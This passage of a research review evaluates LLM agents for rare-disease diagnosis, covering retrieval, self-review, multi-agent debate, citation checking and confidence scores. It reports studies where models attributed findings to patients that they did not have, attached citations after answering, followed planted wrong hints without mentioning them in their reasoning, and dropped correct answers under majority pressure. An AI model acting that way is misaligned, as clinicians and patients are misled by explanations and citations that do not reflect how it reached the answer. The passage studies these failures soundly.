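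Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gains on MME and RAMEDIS to very similar, though not identical, cases in the case bank. They removed exact matches between test patients and the bank, but this would not remove a second record of the same patient that differs by one HPO term, or a sibling with the same disease and nearly the same findings. The 624 RAMEDIS cases cover only 74 diseases, so each disease appears more than eight times on average. The MME cases, like most of the case bank, come from published papers, so the bank could hold another description of the same patient. Finding such a record is closer to looking up the answer than to making a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many near-duplicates remained, but the MME and RAMEDIS figures probably overstate how much case search would help with a new patient.

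Switching off case search doesn't remove all use of past cases, because PubCaseFinder also works by matching published cases. On MME, PubCaseFinder alone ranked the correct disease first in 40% of cases, almost the same as the 42.5% for all the tools with self-review.

The Xinhua subset is a much better test of how DeepRare performs without a matching past case. The full system diagnosed 57 of the 153 patients correctly, compared with 40 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Case search helped even though no patient in the case bank had the same disease as the patient being diagnosed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to cases of other diseases with similar features. Such cases might point the LLM to the right family of diseases, though the newborn's case shows that they can also mislead it.

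DeepRare's Recall@1 fell from 58.3% on all 975 Xinhua test patients to 37.3% on the subset. DeepSeek-V3 alone also fell, from 42.4% to 26.1%, so the diseases in the subset were harder to begin with. DeepRare's lead over the LLM shrank from about 16 percentage points to 11. Past cases therefore seem to explain some of DeepRare's advantage at this hospital, but well under half of it.

Doctors also rely on past cases, and an agent that does so should help patients whose disease is well represented in the case bank. But it helps least with the diseases that have the fewest recorded cases, which are the ones doctors are least likely to recognise unaided.

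### Retrieval can make answers worse

Zhao and colleagues also report results for a simpler system that gave DeepSeek-V3 retrieved material without the rest of DeepRare. Its Recall@1 was lower than that of DeepSeek-V3 alone on four of seven public datasets, falling from 40.1% to 28.6% on RAMEDIS. It was higher on the other three, rising from 5.0% to 42.5% on MME, so the average increased and obscured the losses. The paper does not describe how this system retrieved its material, so the cause is hard to identify.

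The order of retrieval and reasoning may matter a lot. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought and Retrieval Augmented Generation Enhances Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models with access to HPO and OMIM, measuring how often the correct disease was among the first ten suggestions. On clean notes written by GPT-4 from structured case data, retrieving first and then reasoning raised Llama 3.3-70B's rate from 32.7% to 37.9%. On 220 real notes from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the same method lowered it from 30.5% to 27.7%. Real notes are long and contain many details unrelated to the diagnosis, so a search based on all of them returns irrelevant entries.

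When Llama first reasoned about the note and then searched using the findings it had identified, the figure rose to 34.1%. But reasoning without retrieval gave 35.0%, so the gain on these notes seems to have come from the reasoning. DeepRare also extracts findings before it searches, which is consistent with this result, provided it extracts them correctly.

Retrieval can also pass on another model's mistakes. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, tested models on descriptions of the 121 diseases in China's first national rare disease catalogue. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 47.9% to 79.3%, but the knowledge base consisted of ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. The small model was mostly looking up a larger model's answer to the same question,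 so the gain is weaker evidence for retrieval than it appears.

ChatGPT-4o had got 12 of the descriptions wrong, and the researchers deliberately left those errors in the stored answers. Qwen failed on the descriptions whose stored answers were wrong. It also failed on glycogen storage disease, even though the stored answer was correct and it had diagnosed the disease correctly before retrieval. The study is therefore weak evidence that retrieval improves diagnosis, but good evidence that a model will repeat what it retrieves, including errors.

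### How a grounded answer can still be wrong

Some failures come from the age or quality of the source. RareSeek-R1's graph used the February 2025 version of ClinVar and a 2024 version of HGMD. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, so a graph goes out of date quickly unless somebody keeps updating it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that existing graphs miss newly described diseases. Live web search can find a paper published last week, but it can also find a 15-year-old paper linking a gene to a disease on evidence that later work overturned. DeepRare's page filter has no instruction about dates.

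Some patients have a disease that nobody has described, or one whose only report does not mention their particular findings. A search will still return pages, usually about better-known diseases that look similar. If DeepRare's self-review rejects every candidate, it searches more deeply, but for these patients this mainly produces more pages about the wrong diseases, leaving the LLM with plenty of real evidence for each of them and none for the correct diagnosis.

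The hardest failure to notice is a true source applied to the wrong patient. Zhao and colleagues describe a patient with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring disease of the kidney. The diagnosis was listed first among the patient's 20 findings, but DeepRare treated it as just another symptom and ranked CREST syndrome, a form of systemic sclerosis, highest. It cited the real OMIM entry for systemic sclerosis, which correctly lists Raynaud phenomenon (fingers that turn white in the cold) and telangiectasia (small widened blood vessels) as features of CREST.

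DeepRare then counted both features as support for the diagnosis, although neither was on the patient's list. It had apparently copied them from the description of the disease into its account of the patient. The OMIM entry supported what DeepRare wrote about CREST syndrome, so a clinician would have had to check the patient's record to find the mistake.

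## Self-review and debate between agents

DeepRare reviews its own proposed diagnoses before it answers, but it still ranked CREST syndrome first for the kidney patient. Other systems add a separate checking step or have several LLMs discuss the case. All of these designs depend on the review catching what the first pass missed, so it matters how much the two differ.

### DeepRare's self-review

In simplified form, the procedure is:

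```
depth = starting search depth
repeat:
    gather articles, past cases and tool results for the findings
    propose diseases                        (central LLM)
    if there is DNA data:
        revise the list with Exomiser's results   (central LLM)
    for each proposed disease:
        retrieve knowledge about that disease
        ask "is this correct for this patient?"   (same LLM)
        if the answer is "Incorrect", remove the disease
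    increase depth
until at least one disease remains
write the final ranked list with reasons    (same LLM)
```

The LLM that proposes the diseases also reviews them, after retrieving text about each one. If it proposed a disease because it misremembered the features, a catalogue entry may reveal the mistake. The review helps less if the problem is in the patient information or the similar past cases, because the LLM uses the same information and cases again.

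The wording of the prompts also weakens the review. The LLM has to state "Correct" or "Incorrect" before giving its reasons, and because LLMs generate text in order, those reasons cannot change the verdict. The LLM also judges each disease separately. Cornelia de Lange syndrome, judged alone, fits a patient with CTCF-related disorder very well, and the LLM would have to compare the two diseases to detect that the patient's findings can't distinguish them.

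In the final step, DeepRare is prompted to list five diseases regardless of how many survived the review. The prompt includes the first draft as well as the verdicts, so a rejected disease could return. DeepRare also has no option to withhold a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues tested the review only together with the search tools, so the review's own contribution is unknown.

### What gets past the review

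DeepRare answers only after its review has accepted at least one disease. Three specialists classified 200 failures. In each, the correct disease was missing from the final five, so the review had almost certainly accepted a wrong one. The last column of this table is inferred from the categories and was not part of the specialists' analysis.

| Main cause of failure | Cases | Could another look at the same evidence help? |
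|---|---|---|
| Poor weighing of findings | 82 (41%) | Yes, if the reviewer weighs them differently |
| Look-alike disease | 77 (38.5%) | Rarely; it usually takes a new test |
| Related but different disease | 31 (15.5%) | Sometimes |
| Factual error | 5 (2.5%) | Yes, if a source contradicts the error |
| Misuse of retrieved evidence | 5 (2.5%) | Yes, if the reviewer rereads the source and the record |

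Invented or mistaken facts were rarely the main cause of these 200 failures, and even a perfect fact-checker would have addressed at most 10 of them. In many of the others, the correct diagnosis required information that the record did not contain and that further review could not supply. For the newborn with too much ammonia in the blood, measuring orotic acid in the urine often distinguishes the true disease from DeepRare's first choice, but the record had no such result.

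Fact-checking may still be important, because the specialists saw only the errors that remained after retrieval and review, which may already have removed many false statements. They also put each failure in only one category, so a case labelled as poor weighing could also contain an invented finding.

### A checker with computed evidence

Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, gave the reviewer evidence that an LLM had not written. CausalOdyssey, described in October 2026, uses Gemma 4 26B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own hardware. Conventional software first scores diseases against the patient's HPO terms and passes on the top 30, which Gemma reorders. Ordinary code then checks the first-ranked disease in three ways:

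- It lists highly specific findings that at least 80% of people with the disease have and this patient's record lacks.
- It lists the patient's findings that are not known features of the disease.
- It tests whether the biological pathways that Gemma cited involve the disease's genes.

A separate call to Gemma reviews the results and marks the first suggested disease as confirmed, flagged or refuted. The clinician can use this verdict to judge how far to trust the suggestion, but it does not change the ranking. Chen measured how often the first suggestion was correct under each verdict in 1,108 patients from RareBench, a public collection that includes the RAMEDIS, LIRICAL, HMS and MME cases.

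| Verdict | Share of patients | First-ranked disease correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 57.6% | 51.4% |
| Flag | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| Refute | 12.6% | 12.1% |

These figures imply that Gemma confirmed about 83% of its correct first choices and 44% of its wrong ones. So a model can detect some of its own mistakes, at least when it has computed evidence to work from. Gemma's judgement also separated correct choices from wrong ones better than a fixed rule based on the same checks. When Chen used the rule instead, the first choice was correct in 52.7% of the cases it confirmed and 27.5% of those it refuted, a much smaller gap than with Gemma's verdicts. But nearly half of the first choices that Gemma confirmed were still wrong.

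An error rate like that would be a serious problem in a loop like DeepRare's, where one acceptance ends the search. Suppose all five proposed diseases are wrong, and the reviewer accepts each with probability 0.44, independently of the others. It would reject all five with probability 0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055, so the search would widen in only about one in 18 of the cases where it should. DeepRare's real rate could be quite different, because Gemma judged only first-ranked diseases and DeepRare's reviewer has more literature to read.

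### A disease that was never proposed

A checker can accept, reject or reorder only the diseases it receives. For 340 of the 1,122 patients (30%) in Chen's full test, the correct disease was not among the 30 given to Gemma.

| Position of the correct disease before Gemma | Patients | Ranked first after Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 220 |
| 2–5 | 214 | 113 |
| 6–10 | 152 | 48 |
| 11–30 | 161 | 15 |
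| Below 30 | 340 | 0 |

Gemma often raised a disease from fourth place to first, but it could not help the 340 patients in the last group because their correct diseases were not among the candidates. Even a perfect verifier would have rejected every first choice in that group without giving the clinician the right diagnosis. LIRICAL, an older likelihood-ratio tool, placed the correct disease among its own first 30 for 183 of these patients, so better proposals would have helped this group more than better checking.

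DeepRare's loop can in principle find a disease missing from its candidates, because it searches again after rejecting them all. But a longer list of candidates also creates more chances to choose wrongly. When Chen gave Gemma 50 diseases instead of 30, the correct disease reached the top ten more often, but Recall@1 stayed about the same, at 35.0% against 35.3%. Gemma also moved slightly more correct diseases out of first place.

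The LLM's benefit depends on what it is compared with. Gemma raised Recall@1 from 22.7% to 35.3%. Chen then removed one weight from the original scoring formula, a penalty on genes that cause many diseases, and the formula reached 36.3% without any LLM. The full system did better than the revised formula on the metabolic diseases in RAMEDIS (43.6% against 27.6%) but worse on the published cases in the LIRICAL test set (27.0% against 53.0%). Part of the formula's lead on LIRICAL is artificial, because for 54% of those patients, the HPO project's description of the disease cites the patient's own case report. Chen did not run Gemma on the revised formula's candidates, so it is unclear whether the two would work better together.

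A new finding might help more than another review. In another test, Chen hid two findings from each patient's record and kept only the patients whose correct disease then ranked second to tenth. Restoring one hidden finding put the correct disease first for another 11% of them. But CausalOdyssey's follow-up question component suggested asking about a hidden finding only 0.6% of the time, no better than picking a known feature of the leading disease at random.

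### Teams of model doctors

A team of LLMs could check proposed diseases and also suggest more. In Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), three LLM "doctors" discuss a case under an LLM supervisor. Each doctor in turn reads the whole conversation and the supervisor's latest comments, then gives a ranked list of diseases with brief reasons. The supervisor ends the discussion when the list has settled or after a fixed number of turns, then writes the final list without taking a vote.

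MDAgents assesses how complex a case is, then assigns it to a single model or a recruited team of "experts". A team makes initial assessments and discusses them before a final review produces the decision. RareAgents (2024) also imitates a multidisciplinary hospital team.

Discussion between agents can make a model less accurate. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o had an average Recall@1 of 26.2% alone and 20.1% inside MDAgents. DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 27.1% to 18.8%. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own system and may not have found its best settings, but the drop in both models is still notable.

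*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) compared four designs on 302 rare-disease cases, described as they might appear at a first consultation. All four used GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers and gave half marks for a closely related disease, so the scores are not the same as Recall@1.

| Design | How it reaches a decision | Score |
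|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model names one disease. | 48.5% |
| Hierarchical | A "resident" lists three diseases, a "senior resident" keeps two, and an "attending physician" picks one. | 50.0% |
| Collaborative | A "pathologist", an "internist" and a "radiologist" answer independently, and a "chairman" combines their views. | 49.8% |
| Adversarial | A proposer names a disease, a critic attacks it, the proposer defends it, and a judge decides. | 27.3% |

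The small gains from the hierarchical and collaborative designs could easily be random variation. Almasoud's best design led the single agent by only 1.5 percentage points. Chen reran CausalOdyssey on 624 cases, twice as many, with one agent removed at a time. Recall@1 moved by up to 2.4 points even though the removed agents act only after the ranking is complete. It moved because Gemma gives somewhat different answers each time it runs.

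The adversarial design lost 21 points, which is far too many for that explanation to account for. Its critic had to find a contradiction even when the diagnosis was right, and this lowered scores most on easy cases. On allergic diseases, the single agent scored 100% and the adversarial team scored 40%. Sometimes the critic named the correct disease, but the proposer's defence persuaded the judge to keep the wrong one. The correct disease came up during the debate in 44% of cases, so in at least 17% of all cases the team mentioned it but did not choose it.

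Teams of agents did better than a single agent in some specialties. On respiratory diseases, the collaborative design scored 5.0 out of 10 and the single agent scored 1.4. However, each specialty averaged only about nine cases, so a handful of answers could produce a gap like this.

### Does the reviewer need to be a different model?

Letting a model review its own work may help because recognising a wrong diagnosis can be easier than producing the right one, as the reviewer has a specific disease to test against specific evidence. Gemma's verdicts support this view. The opposing argument is that a model's second answer has the same gaps as its first. A model that gives too much weight to a positive antinuclear antibody test will probably do so again when it reviews the case, and retrieved text helps only if it addresses that mistake.

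Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, tested this with MAC teams on 498 RareBench cases. They used three 2025 models and gave every doctor agent the same instructions, so the doctors in a team differed only if their models did. The supervisor was o4-mini in the main tests, and they also tried the other two models as supervisor on the MME cases.

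| Doctors | Recall@1 alone | Recall@1 as a team | Recall@10 alone | Recall@10 as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 31.8% | 32.7% | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 36.6% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 33.3% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| One of each | n/a | 39.3% | n/a | 61.4% |

Combining three copies of the same model did not consistently improve results, and three copies of Gemini did worse than Gemini alone. The team of different models had the best Recall@1, but it beat Gemini alone by fewer than ten patients, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. Its lead of about five points in Recall@10 is more convincing. Different models cover different diseases, so mixing them probably helps mainly by producing more candidate diagnoses.

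In the 40 MME cases, Claude alone ranked the correct disease first in one case, while three Claude doctor agents with a Claude supervisor did so in 11. But the correct disease was already among Claude's first ten in 17 cases, and the discussion raised that to only 18, so it mostly reordered diseases that Claude had already listed. These results suggest that a team of identical models can improve the ranking more than the pessimistic argument would predict, but offers little to a patient whose disease is missing from the model's list.

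Much of the apparent benefit of discussion could have come from the supervisor's own knowledge. On 165 difficult cases from medical journals, not all of them rare diseases, Gemini scored 20.0% alone, and a team of Gemini agents supervised by o4-mini scored 33.9%. But o4-mini scored 32.1% by itself.

### When the team agrees on something false

A mixed team can also lose a correct answer that one member had. On three of the four test sets, Yuan and colleagues found that in 7% to 14% of cases, the mixed team missed a diagnosis that the best single model or same-model team got right, counting an answer as right if the correct disease was anywhere on the final list. The mixed team gained more cases than it lost. Some of the losses may be random variation between runs, but in others the majority overruled a member that was correct.

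One such patient had focal segmental glomerulosclerosis. The published findings match those of the kidney patient for whom DeepRare chose CREST syndrome, so this is probably the same person. The o4-mini doctor ranked the correct disease first. The Gemini doctor ranked it sixth and the Claude doctor left it out, as both favoured metabolic or hormonal diseases. The o4-mini doctor dropped it on its next turn, and the final list did not include it. A team of three o4-mini doctors kept it first throughout.

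The supervisor's instructions to continue the discussion while any disagreement remains probably contribute to such losses, because a doctor with a minority view faces repeated pressure to give way. Yuan and colleagues recommend alerting the user when the models disagree strongly.

The case they present as a success reveals a different problem. The opening message listed three findings: Pierre Robin sequence (a small jaw, a tongue that falls back and often a cleft palate), a high palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The o4-mini doctor first missed the correct diagnosis, cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, but ranked it first after the Gemini doctor suggested it.

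At that point, the Gemini doctor began to treat "multiple posterior rib gaps" and a "crab-like" chest as findings in this patient. These were not in the opening message but had come up earlier in the discussion as features of possible diseases. The Claude doctor called the new detail "game-changing", and the supervisor cited the rib gaps in its closing message as the basis for a unanimous diagnosis.

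The diagnosis was correct, and Yuan and colleagues' summary of the case mentions rib gaps, so the patient may have had them. But the opening message did not mention them. As with CREST syndrome, the models copied features of a disease into their account of the patient. Using models from three companies did not prevent this, because they all received the same conversation. A simple program that compared each cited finding with the opening message could have caught the error.

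## Whether cited sources are real and support the diagnosis

DeepRare ends each answer with a numbered reference list, and the sentences explaining each diagnosis carry matching numbers. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, US and Dutch physicians said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. But a statement can cite a real source and still be false. For the kidney patient, DeepRare cited a genuine OMIM entry, then said the patient had findings that only the entry mentioned.

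### Four questions about one citation

Zhao and colleagues give an example of DeepRare's answer for a patient with methylmalonic acid and too much ammonia in the blood. DeepRare ranks a vitamin B12-responsive form of methylmalonic acidaemia first and cites OMIM entry 251100. That citation raises four separate questions.

| Question | In this example | What Zhao and colleagues checked |
|---|---|---|
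| Existence | Is there an OMIM entry 251100? | Software tested the link, and physicians reviewed a sample of references. |
| Support | Does the entry contain what DeepRare attributes to it? | Physicians judged whether each source was relevant, but did not score each sentence. |
| Fit | Does the entry's description apply to this patient? | Physicians saw the patient's details, but gave no separate score for this. |
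| Influence | Would DeepRare have ranked the disease differently without the entry? | Nobody tested this for individual sources. |

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, draw similar distinctions between existence, support and fit. Influence, or whether the source affected the answer, is less intuitive. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally affected the statement. An LLM can answer from memory and then attach a source that looks suitable. Even if the source is correct, the answer did not depend on it.

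### DeepRare's link check

DeepRare's prompt for the final answer tells the LLM to cite as many sources as it can and not to invent any. Separate software then checks the form of each web address, including whether it names a host, and sends the server an HTTP HEAD request, which asks for a page's status without its text. A success or redirection code counts as a pass. If the server returns an error or takes too long to reply, DeepRare removes the link.

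This check tests only whether a source exists, because the software never reads the page, and even that result can be wrong. Some websites answer a request for a missing page with a success code or redirect it to their home page, and both would pass. A mistyped address would also pass if it led to another real page. For instance, OMIM entry 251000 is one digit away from the entry in the example but covers a different form of the disease. The check can also remove a real article if the publisher's server blocks automated requests. Some references, such as the third one in the example answer, labelled "Similar case", have no link to test.

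### What the physicians rated

Ten physicians specialising in rare diseases reviewed the references in 180 randomly sampled cases. Three of them judged each case independently, and Zhao and colleagues averaged their scores. The mean reference accuracy was 95.4% and the median was 100%.

The paper's abstract describes this result as 95.4% agreement on DeepRare's "reasoning chains", but the physicians rated only the references, counting each as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis. The OMIM entry cited for the kidney patient would probably meet both criteria, since it is a dependable source about the disease DeepRare chose, even though the reasoning was wrong.

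A high score also doesn't mean that the diagnosis was right. On the public test sets, DeepRare's first five suggestions missed the correct disease in about a third of cases. If the 180 cases were similar, the physicians must have accepted most of the references that DeepRare cited for wrong diagnoses, because the average could not have been much above 67% if they had rejected them all.

Zhao and colleagues found two main types of error among the rejected references. In some cases, DeepRare had no real article to link to and generated a plausible address that led to the wrong page. If the link check had already run on these answers, it missed these errors. In others, DeepRare reached the wrong diagnosis and cited sources unrelated to the true disease. Rejecting these sources seems inconsistent with the scoring rule, because they were still relevant to DeepRare's own conclusion. Different physicians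 may have applied the rule differently.

A clinician reads a whole list of references, so small error rates add up. Suppose a list has ten references, and each is accurate with probability 0.954, independently of the others:

0.954¹⁰ ≈ 0.62

About 62% of such lists would be entirely accurate, and 38% would contain at least one bad reference.

The median of 100% means that at least half of the cases had no rejected references, so all the errors fell in the remaining cases, which averaged about 91% or less. Independent errors would give the same median, since 62% of ten-reference lists would have no errors, so the median isn't evidence that errors cluster in certain cases. There is still reason to expect clustering, because both types of error have causes that affect a whole case. One wrong diagnosis can make several references irrelevant, and a disease with few published articles gives the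 LLM few real links to use. If errors do cluster this way, reference lists would be least reliable for the rarest diseases, and the average would not show this.

### Whether real sources support the claims

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the web pages that LLMs cited supported the models' medical answers. For half or more of the answers, the pages did not support everything the model had written. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study.

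In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test for 14 models, most of them recent. The models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes using sections of clinical guidelines, and had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Ordinary code checked the quotations against the guidelines, then an LLM judged whether each quotation supported the whole claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims themselves and mostly agreed with the LLM.

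| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5's low figure is mostly due to quotations that supported only part of a claim. In one answer, it recommended discussing low-dose aspirin with a pregnant patient, to be started from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but not the starting date. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the model had received, they found the missing evidence for many such claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1%. The model had therefore usually been given the evidence but had not quoted it, and a clinician relying on the quotation could not tell such a claim from an invented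 one.

In a rare-disease answer, the unsupported detail might be the age of onset or pattern of inheritance that distinguishes two similar diseases. The test was also fairly easy, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. DeepRare often has to work with only a few case reports, so its citations may well support its claims less often, although nobody has run the same test on it.

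Training also seems to affect how well a model's citations support its claims. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 cited claims from two versions of a medical agent. They judged 29.9% of the claims unsupported in the version trained only to reach correct answers, and 5.2% in the version also trained to cite faithfully. The researchers included extra claims that looked fabricated, so neither number is a normal error rate. But the gap suggests that rewarding a model only for correct answers does not teach it to cite well.

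These studies mostly measure whether sources support a claim, and much less whether the diagnosis fits the patient. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes checking an answer one fact at a time against retrieved sources. For a diagnosis, a check like this would have to compare the patient's findings with the patient's notes, because the disease entry would appear to confirm them even if the patient didn't have them.

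### Whether the written reasons explain the answer

Reading a source cannot reveal whether it influenced the model. Researchers have to change what the model receives and see whether its output changes.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on general-knowledge questions. The model answered from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, citing an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

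On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better overall. These results show that a model can choose a citation by matching words. They are not estimates for DeepRare, because a larger model might be less affected, and a citation that stays in place can still have been added after the answer was formed.

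Other experiments test whether a model's answer depends on the reasons it gives. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to three 2025 models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model listed its reasoning steps and the words in the question that each step relied on. Blanking out those words, one step at a time, changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, removed the clinical concepts that six mostly smaller models had cited on 150 questions. The answer changed for 23.3% of all the concepts removed and for 19.2% of those that were symptoms.

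These low percentages are weaker evidence of false explanations than they seem. If a patient has five typical findings of a disease, a good doctor would often make the same diagnosis from four of them. The experiments show that a single finding was rarely necessary, not that the model ignored it. The models that Bolla and colleagues tested also sometimes gave different answers to an identical question, so some of the changes may have been random rather than caused by the missing concept. Random variation might also explain why removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

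A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing because they knew what had changed the models' answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the added line in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

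DeepRare's central LLM receives something comparable to the artificial hints in exam questions, because its prompt contains disease suggestions from PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder and an LLM's early guess alongside the retrieved articles. It could adopt a suggested disease and then cite articles to justify it. The influence of DeepRare's self-review may be hidden in a similar way. The final prompt includes the review's verdicts but forbids the LLM to list the review as a source type. This may encourage the LLM to cite the underlying articles, but the reader can't see when a statement began as the LLM's own judgement.

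The tests with parts of the system switched off showed that retrieval influences DeepRare's answers overall, but they cannot show which source affected a particular diagnosis. Researchers could check this by running the case with and without a cited article, several times each to allow for random variation.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues the closest existing attempt to measure faithfulness in medicine, but notes that it used only multiple-choice questions. Until someone runs a similar test on full diagnostic reports, clinicians should treat DeepRare's written reasons as an argument to check, not as a record of how it reached the diagnosis.

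### How much harm a false statement could do

A single hallucination rate counts an invented citation the same as an invented treatment instruction. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, separated hallucinations by severity in an audit of 500 orthodontic answers from five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found at least one hallucination in 89.8% of the answers, but only 13.0% contained one that could change a treatment decision, such as a detailed description of a clinical protocol that does not exist. Most of the others involved citations that the researchers could not verify.

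The models had no access to search, and 45 of the 100 questions contained an invented detail, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use or to DeepRare, but the comparison between models is more informative. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while rates of clinically important errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. A hospital that chose a model by its overall rate would mostly be selecting for better citations.

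Allaf and Ozcan assigned the severity levels themselves. They placed unverifiable citations in the lowest level because these make an answer harder to check but do not change the advice. That ranking is less clearly justified for rare diseases, where a doctor may have little except the source to judge a claim by. An invented instruction is still more dangerous than an unverifiable citation, and DeepRare's web version suggests treatments as well as diagnoses. The review of 180 cases did not assess the treatment suggestions, and it gave every reference equal weight, whether it supported background information or the main reason for a diagnosis.

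## How confidence scores are produced and what they mean

After checking the references, a clinician still has to decide which of the suggested diseases to test for. A confidence score could help, but its meaning is often unclear. One system may calculate "80%" from disease statistics, while another may report a number that an LLM generated when prompted to rate its confidence.

### Probability from likelihood ratios

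LIRICAL calculates a probability for each disease in its database. It starts with the disease's probability before considering the findings, then adjusts it using each finding's likelihood ratio. If a finding occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 1% of everyone else, its ratio is 80. A ratio below 1 makes the disease less likely. LIRICAL calculates these ratios from frequencies in the HPO database, as *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* explains.

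The calculation uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 50,000 people and the patient's findings have a combined likelihood ratio of 5,000. The prior odds are about 0.00002, so the posterior odds are about 0.1, which is a probability of 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. One further finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to about 2 and the probability to about 67%. If an LLM invented that finding while reading the notes, the correct probability is still about 9%, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

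The starting probability matters just as much. LIRICAL's original version gives every disease the same starting probability regardless of how common it is, 1 in 8,297 with a 2024 version of the database. This in effect assumes that the patient has one of the listed diseases. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* introduces ClintLR, an extension that lets a clinician raise the starting probability for a group of diseases. At a setting of 5, the starting probability of each disease in a small group is about six times higher. The table applies the same invented findings to each starting probability.

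| Starting probability | Combined ratio of 5,000 | With the further finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (general population) | 9% | 67% |
| 1 in 8,297 (LIRICAL's original version) | 38% | 92% |
| 6 in 8,297 (ClintLR at a setting of 5) | 78% | 99% |

The 9% figure would apply to a random member of the public, and the 78% figure to a patient whose specialist already suspects that family of diseases. A clinician can't interpret the result without knowing which starting probability the software used.

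LIRICAL also multiplies the ratios as if the findings were independent. In a case described in *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities*, it used exome data and seven findings to rank the gene ARID1B first, with a probability of 96%. Three of the seven findings were feeding difficulties, aspiration (food or fluid entering the airway) and recurrent infections due to aspiration. These are related, so LIRICAL probably counted some evidence more than once. Other evidence also supported the diagnosis, which may well have been right even if 96% was too high.

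Overcounting may help explain why LIRICAL's percentages are far too high. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran LIRICAL on 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases, those affecting fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. Combined ratios exceeded 10²⁹, and in 79.8% of cases the leading disease's probability was at the top of its range. Such figures would be accurate only if LIRICAL ranked the correct disease first in at least about 80% of cases. Chen found that it did so in 28% of the RareBench patients, who are a different group. The ratios can still put the diseases in a useful order.

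*CAVaLRi* describes a related tool that adds a likelihood ratio for whether a variant follows the disease through the family. The tool also learns from data how much weight to give the findings, the variant and the family evidence. Learning these weights could correct some overconfidence, but it doesn't directly address overlap between individual findings.

### Exomiser's composite scores

Exomiser's combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, is better read as a measure of relative strength than as a probability. It combines a variant score and a phenotype score. Exomiser halves the phenotype score if the patient's variants don't fit the disease's pattern of inheritance, according to *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization*.

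A logistic regression, a formula that turns several numbers into one between 0 and 1, combines the two scores. The developers trained it on 10,000 disease-causing and 10,000 benign variants, according to Switzerland Omics' *Exomiser Scoring and Ranking* (2025). Half of the training variants caused disease, but a patient may have hundreds of candidates, of which only one or two matter. Two genes in the same patient can both score 0.9, so that score can't mean a 90% chance of being the sole cause.

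Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores can be more informative than the top score itself. They describe each score as the sum of two parts:

score of candidate d = b + r(d)

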